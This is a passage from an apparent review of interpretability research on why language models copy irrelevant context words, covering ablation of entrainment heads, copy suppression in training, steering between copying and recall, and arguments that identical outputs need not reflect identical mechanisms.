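Liu and Chu looked directly for heads shared across relations. They ran a similar search on whole sentences in six models, once for each of 16 relations, and counted a head as shared if at least eight searches switched it off. Their optimiser stopped pushing once the model preferred its normal answer over the context sentence, and it was penalised for changing the model's predictions without context. Both rules should limit overshooting. The shared heads made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads. These figures are averages over the six models, with a true statement about another subject as the context.

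| Heads switched off | Sentence entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads, as many as the shared set | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| Heads found for the relation in question | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |

The shared heads account for a little under half of the effect, and the heads found for each relation account for nearly all of it.

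A larger correction is that the pull to repeat an irrelevant sentence seems to explain little of the accuracy models lose after reading it, although outputs alone would suggest it as the cause. The context lowered these models' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points, and removing almost all of the entrainment recovered only 1.4. Damage from the ablation may hide some of the benefit, since ablating the same heads lowered accuracy by 6.8 points when there was no context. But that damage can't explain the result for the base version of Gemma, whose accuracy collapsed to 7.8% with the context. Ablation cut its entrainment from 2.42 to 0.56 but raised its accuracy only to 9.5%, while the same ablated model scored 39.9% without context, so most of the collapse must have another cause.

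Zheng and Shi tested how well heads found for one relation work on others. They ran searches on 19 relations in four families, including taxonomy ("The sparrow is a kind of bird") and part-whole relations, and switched off the top 80 heads each time. They measured recovery, the share of the lost margin that switching off the heads restores. A recovery of 1 means the margin is as large as it was without the distracting sentence.

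| Source of the 80 heads | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| A search over all the relations together | 1.46 |
| A search on the target relation alone | 1.40 |
| A search on the target's family | 1.31 |
| The same family search, leaving out the 80 heads from the search over all relations | 0.96 |
| Heads that single-relation searches rarely selected | 0.08 |
| Random heads | -0.09 |

Heads found for one relation worked best on that relation, less well on others in its family, and least well on other families. Zheng and Shi conclude that each search finds both a shared core and parts sensitive to the relation. They found the same pattern in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

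As evidence for the core, they note that 75 of the 80 heads from the combined search also turned up in at least one single-relation search. About 63 of the 80 would do so by chance, because each of the 19 single-relation searches selects 80 of 1,024 heads. The average overlap is more convincing. A single-relation search shared 32.8 heads with the combined one on average, compared with 6.25 expected by chance.

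The three sets of results are compatible. Niu and colleagues were right that the searches return different heads for different relations, but their broader claim doesn't follow, because many of those heads do the same job for other relations. On prompts with no distractor, top-3 accuracy at naming a star's constellation fell from 85.6% to 41.7% when Zheng and Shi switched off 80 heads chosen for country capitals. It was 87.8% when they switched off the 80 heads from the combined search instead.

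A recovery above 1 is again an overshoot, and Zheng and Shi checked how much of it comes from setting outputs to zero. On 100 prompts, they replaced the heads' outputs at the last position with those from the same query without the distracting sentence. This restored 60.4% of the lost margin, raising the gold token's score and lowering the distractor's. The figure is more realistic than 146%, but it leaves out the heads' effects at earlier positions.

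All three searches used context sentences from the same relation as the query, often with similar wording, so the heads they found may be doing induction. The behavioural evidence for blind copying comes from single random words such as "Promotion", and none of the three reports what happens with such words when the heads are turned off. None of them tested whether the ablated model can still take a correct answer from a document, which a retrieval system needs to do. Zheng and Shi came closest by having the model learn arbitrary pairings from the prompt. Turning the heads off lowered top-10 accuracy from 66.9% to 61.0%, so they seem to do some useful work too.

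### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy well, rather than heads that cause distraction, and tested what each one copies. They used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contained a string of random tokens, then the word, then the same string again. They took each head's output at the end of the repeated string, where the word should come next, and inserted it into a prompt whose first half had different tokens. If this made "ax" more likely, even though "w" should come next, the head was probably carrying the whole word, and they called it a concept induction head. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens throughout and checked only the next token.

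The lists of token heads and concept heads hardly overlapped. When a word is about to be repeated, token heads attend to its next token, while concept heads attend to its end, where earlier work suggests that models assemble a word's meaning.

Feucht and colleagues then mean-ablated each group. The tasks gave the model a list of ten items and the start of a second list that repeated or transformed them. The results for Llama-2-7B were as follows.

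| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copy English words | Survives | Survives |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Survives | Much worse |

This double dissociation shows why copying ordinary English is a poor test of which mechanism a model is using. Either group of heads can do it alone, so the output looks the same whichever group is missing.

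Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase after Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 of its token heads. Asked to repeat a sentence that begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", it produced "I have reread my comments on his lines" and reordered the rest. Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as a more compact expression with the same purpose. These are individual examples, and the researchers chose 32 heads because ablating more could stop the copying altogether, but they show that the models can still paraphrase when verbatim copying fails.

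Another experiment tested what information the concept heads carry. The researchers took these heads' outputs from a prompt for translating a word such as "child" from Spanish into Italian and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model often then gave the Chinese for "child". The heads had passed on the word's meaning, while other parts of the model determined the output language.

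So copying by token and copying by meaning are different processes in these models, and it was right to treat them separately in the behavioural experiments with mixed languages. But the separation was weaker for single-token words, and entrainment studies nearly always score a single token. Ablating token heads also had a less clear effect in Pythia, one of the two model families behind the scaling results.

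Semantic copying and semantic filtering are easy to confuse because both use meaning, but they have opposite effects on a word's probability. When the query is about Germany, a concept head that carries "Paris" over from the sentence about France makes "Paris" more likely, whereas a semantic filter would make it less likely. The ablations by Feucht and colleagues don't show any head suppressing a word that doesn't fit, but the researchers weren't looking for one.

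Ablation can test the difference. Ablating a concept head should make a distractor less likely if the head was helping to copy it, while ablating a filter should make the distractor more likely. If someone ran the entrainment prompts with the concept heads ablated and "Paris" became less likely, then part of what looks like mechanical copying would be copying by meaning.

### A repeated name and a late brake

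The clearest case of a model suppressing a word it would otherwise copy comes from a naming task. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". But "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" only once, so a tendency to repeat earlier words favours the wrong name.

Researchers knew before 2026 that trained models contain heads that work against this tendency. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 Small that move candidate names towards the output, and others that suppress the repeated name. McDougall and colleagues (2024) then studied copy suppression more generally. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) summarises that work as showing that a head can reduce the support earlier components have given to a token. Both studies examined finished models, so neither showed how the balance between copying and suppression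 arises.

Dahiya and Blondin followed the naming task through the training of three Pythia models. Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the right name has a higher logit than the repeated one, so guessing gives 50%. All three models started near 50%. Within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, they fell well below that because they systematically gave the repeated name the higher logit. Accuracy later came close to 100%.

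The dip also appeared in nine more training runs of the 160-million-parameter model with different random seeds, data orders or starting parameters, where the lowest accuracy averaged 27.7%. It persisted with new names, new sentences and names made of two tokens. The model's general ability to predict text kept improving during the dip. Someone reading its output would have missed the problem, because its most likely next word was neither of the two names on 98.7% of prompts.

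Dahiya and Blondin next looked for the heads responsible for the wrong preference. They selected heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another by replacing each head's output at the last position with its average over prompts in which no name was repeated. To check that the heads copy a name, they changed only the information that the heads read at the first "John", substituting the other name. The heads' support moved to the substituted name in all the models tested.

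They then found the head whose ablation at the end of training most weakened the preference for the right name, and traced it back through training. Finally, they transplanted the head's final parameters into the model at its low point and changed nothing else. The margin in this table is the right name's logit minus the repeated name's.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the low point | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
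| Margin at the low point | -0.75 | -0.70 | -0.54 |
| Change in that margin with the copying heads neutralised | +0.80 | +0.29 | +0.38 |
| Suppressing head's attention to the second mention, low point → end | 0.9% → 93.4% | 6.2% → 33.6% | 1.4% → 52.7% |
| Margin lost at the end of training with the suppressing head neutralised | 2.66 | 1.76 | 1.59 |
| Margin at the low point after the transplant | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
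| Accuracy at the low point after the transplant | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |

Copying was already hurting performance when the suppressing head was almost inactive. In the smallest model, only 1,000 steps after the low point, that head put 85% of its attention on the second "John" and lowered the name's logit. The transplant is strong evidence that the head's later learning matters, because one head's parameters were enough to turn a wrong preference into a right one on most prompts. It closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to the final margin. But the head isn't the only thing that limits copying, since the finished models still preferred the right name on 78%, 90% and 99% of prompts without it.

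A further experiment shows that the same information can hurt a model early in training and help it later. In the smallest model, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the internal state at the second "John" with one from a prompt that had a different name there. The margin rose by 0.95 at the low point and fell by 4.12 at the end of training. Replacing the state with random numbers of the same overall size had nearly identical effects (+0.92 and -4.13), so the changes came from removing the original information rather than from adding another name.

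Similar reversals occurred in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo-1B, although in OLMo the early benefit was tiny (0.04 logits, compared with a loss of 5.14 at the end). Dahiya and Blondin don't claim that these models use the same heads, and they leave open why copying comes first. Suppression may be useless until there is copying to suppress, or the training data may favour that order. Körner and colleagues' translation model also copied before it could translate, but their experiments didn't isolate a comparable mechanism for suppressing copying.

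This is the best support so far for the argument about two mechanisms. If the model made only a single estimate for each earlier word, we wouldn't expect a separate part that makes a copied word less likely and develops on its own schedule. Such a part exists in the naming task and in one of the families that Kukreja and colleagues studied.

But it isn't a semantic filter as they describe it. The prompts use each name in both roles, so nothing about the meaning of "John" makes it wrong. A head could succeed by suppressing whichever name has occurred twice, without representing who gave the drink to whom. That rule wouldn't suppress "Munich" after a single false statement about Germany's capital. The timing doesn't apply to the scaling results either, because Kukreja and colleagues compared fully trained models, and even the fully trained 160-million-parameter Pythia has its suppressing head.

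### Pushing a model to copy or to recall

A filter that checks context against stored knowledge would have to decide which of the two to follow. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tried to control that decision by steering. They wrote pairs of sentences that contain the same wrong answer. For a question about the continent of Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, one sentence claims that it lies on the continent of "Dublin", and the other describes Dublin's weather for gardeners. They recorded the model's activations on thousands of such pairs and took the difference of the averages:

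```
v              = mean activation (irrelevant sentence)
               - mean activation (relevant sentence)
new activation = old activation + strength · v
```

A positive strength should make the model treat a sentence as irrelevant and answer from memory, while a negative strength should make it treat the sentence as relevant and copy from it.

Inducing copying and restoring recall both worked to some extent in three models with 1 or 2 billion parameters. An intervention strength of -3 induced copying with little loss of fluency, whether the researchers applied it at the subject of the question, the wrong answer or the last token. Restoring recall took a strength of +30, worked only at the wrong answer and made the text much less fluent. Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall.

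"Easier" here refers to the size of the push and the choice of position, not to the success rate. On one set of questions, the best setting for restoring the remembered answer worked in 66% of cases for Gemma2-2B, while the best setting for producing the copied answer worked in only 34%. The prompt may also explain part of the asymmetry, because the models were instructed to copy an answer from the context if there was one and to use their own knowledge otherwise. Farahani and colleagues list this among their limitations.

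The steering vector is the closest these studies come to an internal signal of relevance. Reversing it can make a model copy a word it would otherwise have ignored, which suggests that the model's estimate of relevance controls how much it copies. However, the vector is an average difference between relevant and irrelevant sentences, so it includes everything that separates them. The relevant sentences name the subject of the question and state the relation it asks about, and the irrelevant ones do neither. The vector might therefore represent little more than whether a word follows text that matches the question. Shared wording is also a confound in the scaling results.

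It is also evidence against a filter that rejects falsehoods, because without steering the models nearly always accepted the relevant sentences, which are false.

The internal changes also differ from those in the naming task. When steering restored recall, attention to the wrong answer dropped in later layers and attention to the subject of the question rose, so support for the wrong answer never built up. In the naming task, some attention heads raise the repeated name and another lowers it. Only the mechanism in the naming task resembles the account in which a model copies first and filters afterwards, but both could look like successful filtering from the model's outputs alone. Cheng and colleagues' competing pathways add a third possibility, that the remembered answer outweighs the one from the context.

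### Which inferences survive, and the missing filter

The table sets the main inferences from outputs against these results.

| Inference from outputs | Verdict from internal experiments |
|---|---|
| An earlier word gets a boost that is separate from the context's effect on the right answer | Confirmed for sentences about capital cities; not tested for lone random words |
| The boost ignores meaning | Refined: some heads copy nonsense, but ablating entrainment heads can also demote an associated word that isn't in the prompt |
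| Each relation has its own entrainment heads | Corrected to a shared core with parts that depend on the relation |
| Copying by token and copying by meaning are different processes | Confirmed for words of several tokens, with weaker evidence for single tokens and in Pythia |
| Entrainment is the main reason that irrelevant context lowers accuracy | Contradicted in at least one model, where removing most of the entrainment hardly helped |
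| Models hold back words that copying favours | Confirmed for repeated names |
| A semantic filter holds back false or unsuitable answers, and strengthens with model size | Not tested |

None of these studies has located the filter that Kukreja and colleagues propose. The head searches were unlikely to find it, because they look for heads whose removal widens the gold token's margin. Removing a filter would narrow that margin, so optimising for a wider one would leave the filter switched on. The contexts in all three searches were also unsuitable, because they contained no false statements that contradict the answer to the query.

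A search for the filter would reverse the optimiser's goal and use contexts that are supposed to engage the filter. With "The capital of Germany is Munich." in front of the query, the optimiser would look for heads whose removal raises "Munich". If those heads act as a filter, removing them should have little effect on "Munich" when there is no context, and little effect on "Telescope" after the context "Telescope." Rewording the false statement would show whether the heads respond to the claim or to the repeated phrase. If filtering strengthens with size, removing them should raise "Munich" more in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia than in the 410-million one. Finding such heads would be the first direct evidence for the explanation the scaling results were meant to support. Not finding them wouldn't rule out a filter, since it could be spread over many heads or lie outside the heads.

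## Why identical outputs can come from different mechanisms

Two systems can respond identically to every input and still work differently inside. An experimenter might therefore never be able to tell from outputs alone whether a model has a semantic filter, but might find one by searching inside the model.

### Block's lookup table

The best-known example is a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which holds a typed conversation of up to an hour by looking up its replies. Programmers first list every conversation of that length in which the machine's replies are sensible. When a person types an opening sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each new sentence from the person, it repeats the search using everything typed so far. The replies are always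 sensible, but Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

Block argued against the view that a capacity for sensible replies is enough for intelligence. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. Inferences about mechanisms depend only on a weaker conclusion, that matching behaviour doesn't determine the mechanism, and this holds whoever is right about intelligence. Anyone could in principle fill a table with a language model's outputs, and the table would match the model's behaviour without sharing its organisation.

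Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, so his example doesn't show that a lookup table is a likely explanation of any behaviour. He discusses an estimate of 10^1500 strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering only ten-token prompts would need about 10^47 rows. A model with 13 billion parameters can't contain that table, but we know this from its size, not its outputs. Block also accepts that behaviour is evidence about mechanisms, since he thinks psychologists' experiments count overwhelmingly against lookup in people.

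### Two programs with the same probabilities

The rival explanations of entrainment can match without an enormous table. Imagine two programs that start from the same logits and use the same estimate, r, of how well a word in the context fits the query, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly):

```
copy, then filter:  new logit = old logit + 5 - 5 · (1 - r)
single predictor:   new logit = old logit + 5 · r
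```

The first program adds 5 to every word in the context, then subtracts more from the words that fit worse. The second makes one adjustment in proportion to the fit. With invented values of r for the query about Germany's capital, they do this:

| Word in the context | r | Copying | Filtering | Net rise, first program | Rise, second program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope | 0.4 | +5 | -3 | +2 | +2 |
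| Munich | 0.5 | +5 | -2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Paris | 0.8 | +5 | -1 | +4 | +4 |

Suppose the vocabulary has four words, with logits of 8 for "Berlin", 5 for "Munich", 4 for "Paris" and -2 for "Telescope" before the context is added. After "The capital of Germany is Munich.", both programs give "Berlin" 61.5%, "Munich" 37.3%, "Paris" 1.1% and "Telescope" almost 0%. They agree on every other prompt too, because 5 - 5(1 - r) always equals 5r. Comparing model sizes doesn't distinguish them either, because if a larger model has a different constant or different values of r, making the same change in both programs keeps their outputs equal.

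The two programs produce the same output through different steps. In the first, copying raises the score for "Munich" to 10, above "Berlin", and the filter then lowers it to 7.5. If a researcher sets the filter's output to zero, "Munich" stays at 10 and becomes the answer. The second program makes only one adjustment, and switching it off returns "Munich" to 5.

### The Clock and the Pizza

A real example comes from modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock face, so that 10 plus 3 is 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping round at 59. The networks they analysed most closely arranged the numbers in circles. A network using the Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. One using the Pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and works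 out which slice that point is in. For one circle, the logits for a possible answer c to the sum a + b are:

```
Clock: logit of c = cos(w · (a + b - c))
Pizza: logit of c = |cos(w · (a - b) / 2)| · cos(w · (a + b - c))
```

Here w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both formulas give their highest value when c is the right answer, but the Pizza formula has an extra factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. If consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle, this factor is 1 when a and b are equal and only 0.03 when they differ by 29. When they differ by 29, the averaged point is close to the centre, where the slices meet.

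Networks compensate for this weakness by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles. A Clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

There are only 3,481 pairs of numbers, so a tester could try them all. If both networks get every pair right, their answers can't distinguish them, but their logits can. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the right answer's logit depended on the distance between a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. This example is therefore a stronger warning for studies that count right answers than for entrainment studies that examine logits.

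Later researchers dispute that the two algorithms are different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of four types and studied whole groups of neurons. In the first layer of neurons after attention, the supposed Clock and Pizza networks both mostly formed the disc that results from adding two points on a circle. Two of the original networks published by Zhong and colleagues also formed this disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm, as originally described, doesn't arise naturally.

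Their own comparisons still show some differences between the supposed Clock and Pizza networks. They used a statistical distance that is near zero when two groups of networks have the same distribution of results. The distance was only 0.03 for the inputs that activated neurons most strongly, but 0.78 for a measure of whether the two inputs affect the output in the same way, which Zhong and colleagues had designed to tell the algorithms apart. Even that measure doesn't classify every network correctly.

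*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two views. In both kinds of network, each group of neurons favours answers at a regular spacing, about four apart in one case, and the groups together single out one number. The networks share this general method although their neurons differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the broader point that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction, so one circuit can have several. Similarly, the two invented programs both boost words according to their fit when described at one level, and the filter in one of them appears only at a finer level. A claim that a model has two mechanisms therefore has to specify the level of abstraction.

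### Parts that cancel or replace each other

A mechanism can also be undetectable from outputs because another part of the model cancels its effect. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a tiny network that computes ReLU(x) - ReLU(x) + x, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The first two terms always cancel, so the output is x for every input, as it would be without them. Removing just one of them changes the output for every positive x. Similarly, if a copier added 3 to a token's score and a filter subtracted 3, there would be no measurable entrainment, and an experimenter might conclude that the model doesn't copy.

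Redundant parts can be just as hard to detect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the naming task with Mary and John. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads help output the right name. Removing all three changes the margin by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

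Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers test one component at a time in the intact model. They therefore remove the main heads first, then look for components whose removal now does more harm than before. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, compared with 0.665 for the best method that left the main heads in place.

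Many of these parts may not be dormant. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually weakened and reversed the signal that four models use to judge whether a statement is true. Of the 81 components they tested downstream of that signal, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those 68 pushed against the signal. They conclude that what looks like repair is mostly the release of existing opposition. If they are right, a model could hold back copied words by opposing strong signals in general, and its behaviour might look like that of a filter that uses meaning.

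Compensation can also occur when parts of a model are compressed but remain active, rather than removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found it in Pythia-410M after the weights of selected heads were stored with 4 bits each. Two models with equal entrainment could therefore react differently to compression if one has more redundancy.

### What outputs can still decide

Outputs can rule out a mechanism if they contradict a definite prediction it makes. The answer "Japanese" after a sentence about Honda ruled out token copying as the whole explanation, and the large gains for false answers in Cerebras-GPT ruled out a plain cache.

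New prompts can also separate explanations that agreed on the old ones. Suppose the filter in the first invented program can subtract at most 3. The two programs still agree on "Telescope", "Munich" and "Paris", because none of these words requires subtracting more than 3. But for a word with a fit of 0.1, the first program gives a rise of 2 and the second a rise of 0.5. Someone could make the single predictor also give 2 by adding a rule that treats any r below 0.4 as 0.4, but they would then need a reason for the rule or another prediction to test it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) states that additional tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit. They might not shrink it to one, since the original two programs give the same results on every prompt.

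Further training can also reveal differences. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks that used the same algorithm for modular addition but spread it over different numbers of neurons. By equalising the strength of the learning signal that each neuron received, they increased the effective number in use from about 154 to 254 out of 256. Accuracy on new sums was similar, at 99.8% and 97.6%. But the network that effectively used fewer neurons learned subtraction about twice as fast, while the other coped better when neurons were randomly deleted. Someone who could train the networks further would see the difference in learning speed without examining their neurons.

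The choice between mechanisms doesn't always matter. A developer who wants to know how often retrieved documents will mislead a finished model can use either invented program, because both give the same forecast. Similarly, Block imagines Martians who behave like people but process information differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. The choice between mechanisms does matter when the developer plans to change the model, because only the first program has a filter that compression or retraining could damage separately.

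### Several circuits for one behaviour

Looking inside a model doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that can reproduce a behaviour without the rest. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, and they found 85 that worked perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each as sets of logic gates, or about 45,500 in total.

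Larger networks of this kind had more explanations, while networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer, at least up to four tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may differ from these toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why. They also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation may only need to help people predict and control the network.

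Another reply is that many of these circuits may be samples of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in which a model sees tokens A, B, C and D, later sees A, B and C again, and must output D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using groups of tokens that were common or rare in the training text. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped the models copy common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

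This result strengthens the case against treating different lists of entrainment heads as different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their method can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations first confirmed that the two tasks relied on different parts of the model, and the circuit method then also found the difference. The method might therefore help separate copying from recall in larger models.

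Alternative circuits aren't always interchangeable, though, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the ones it studied were not. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that in pre-trained language models, alternatives are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. This could complicate research on distraction, because the most interesting prompts are often those where the model gives the right and wrong answers nearly equal probability.

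Internal access helps because it allows more tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a system in which two parts, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Either part alone is enough to explain every output. Setting the parts to chosen values one at a time shows that both are connected to the output, which no ordinary input could reveal.

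### What closed models leave out

Outside researchers can't intervene in a closed commercial model, and often they see only its text. From text alone, a Clock network and a Pizza network that always chose the right answer would look identical. Researchers can estimate a word's probability by asking the same question many times, but the estimates are poor for unlikely words. At the average probabilities for random words in Llama-3.1-8B, a researcher would expect to see the word about 0.3 times in 1,000 answers without the context and 3.5 times with it.

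A list of the most likely tokens is more useful. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user shows a working request for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, an older model. If the right answer and the distractor are both on the list, the difference between their log-probabilities gives the exact margin. But the distractor's average rank in Llama-3.1-8B was only 37.5 even after its large rise on questions about capital cities, so a list of 20 would usually miss it. The request also returns probabilities only for text that the model writes, whereas Liu and Chu's method requires the probability of a sentence that the researcher chooses.

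Access to newer models is more restricted. OpenAI's documentation page *Create chat completion* says that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum thread last active in March 2026, includes an error message that rejects requests for log-probabilities from reasoning models. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread from January 2026, a user obtained log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by turning reasoning off, but lost them when requiring answers in a fixed format.

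Researchers need to check each model and its settings, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI recommended to developers in November 2026. Turning reasoning off also changes what they measure. A reasoning model may write the distractor, the right answer or both in its intermediate steps, and those words then become part of the context for its final answer. Log-probabilities obtained without reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to how easily an irrelevant word distracts the same model when it reasons first.
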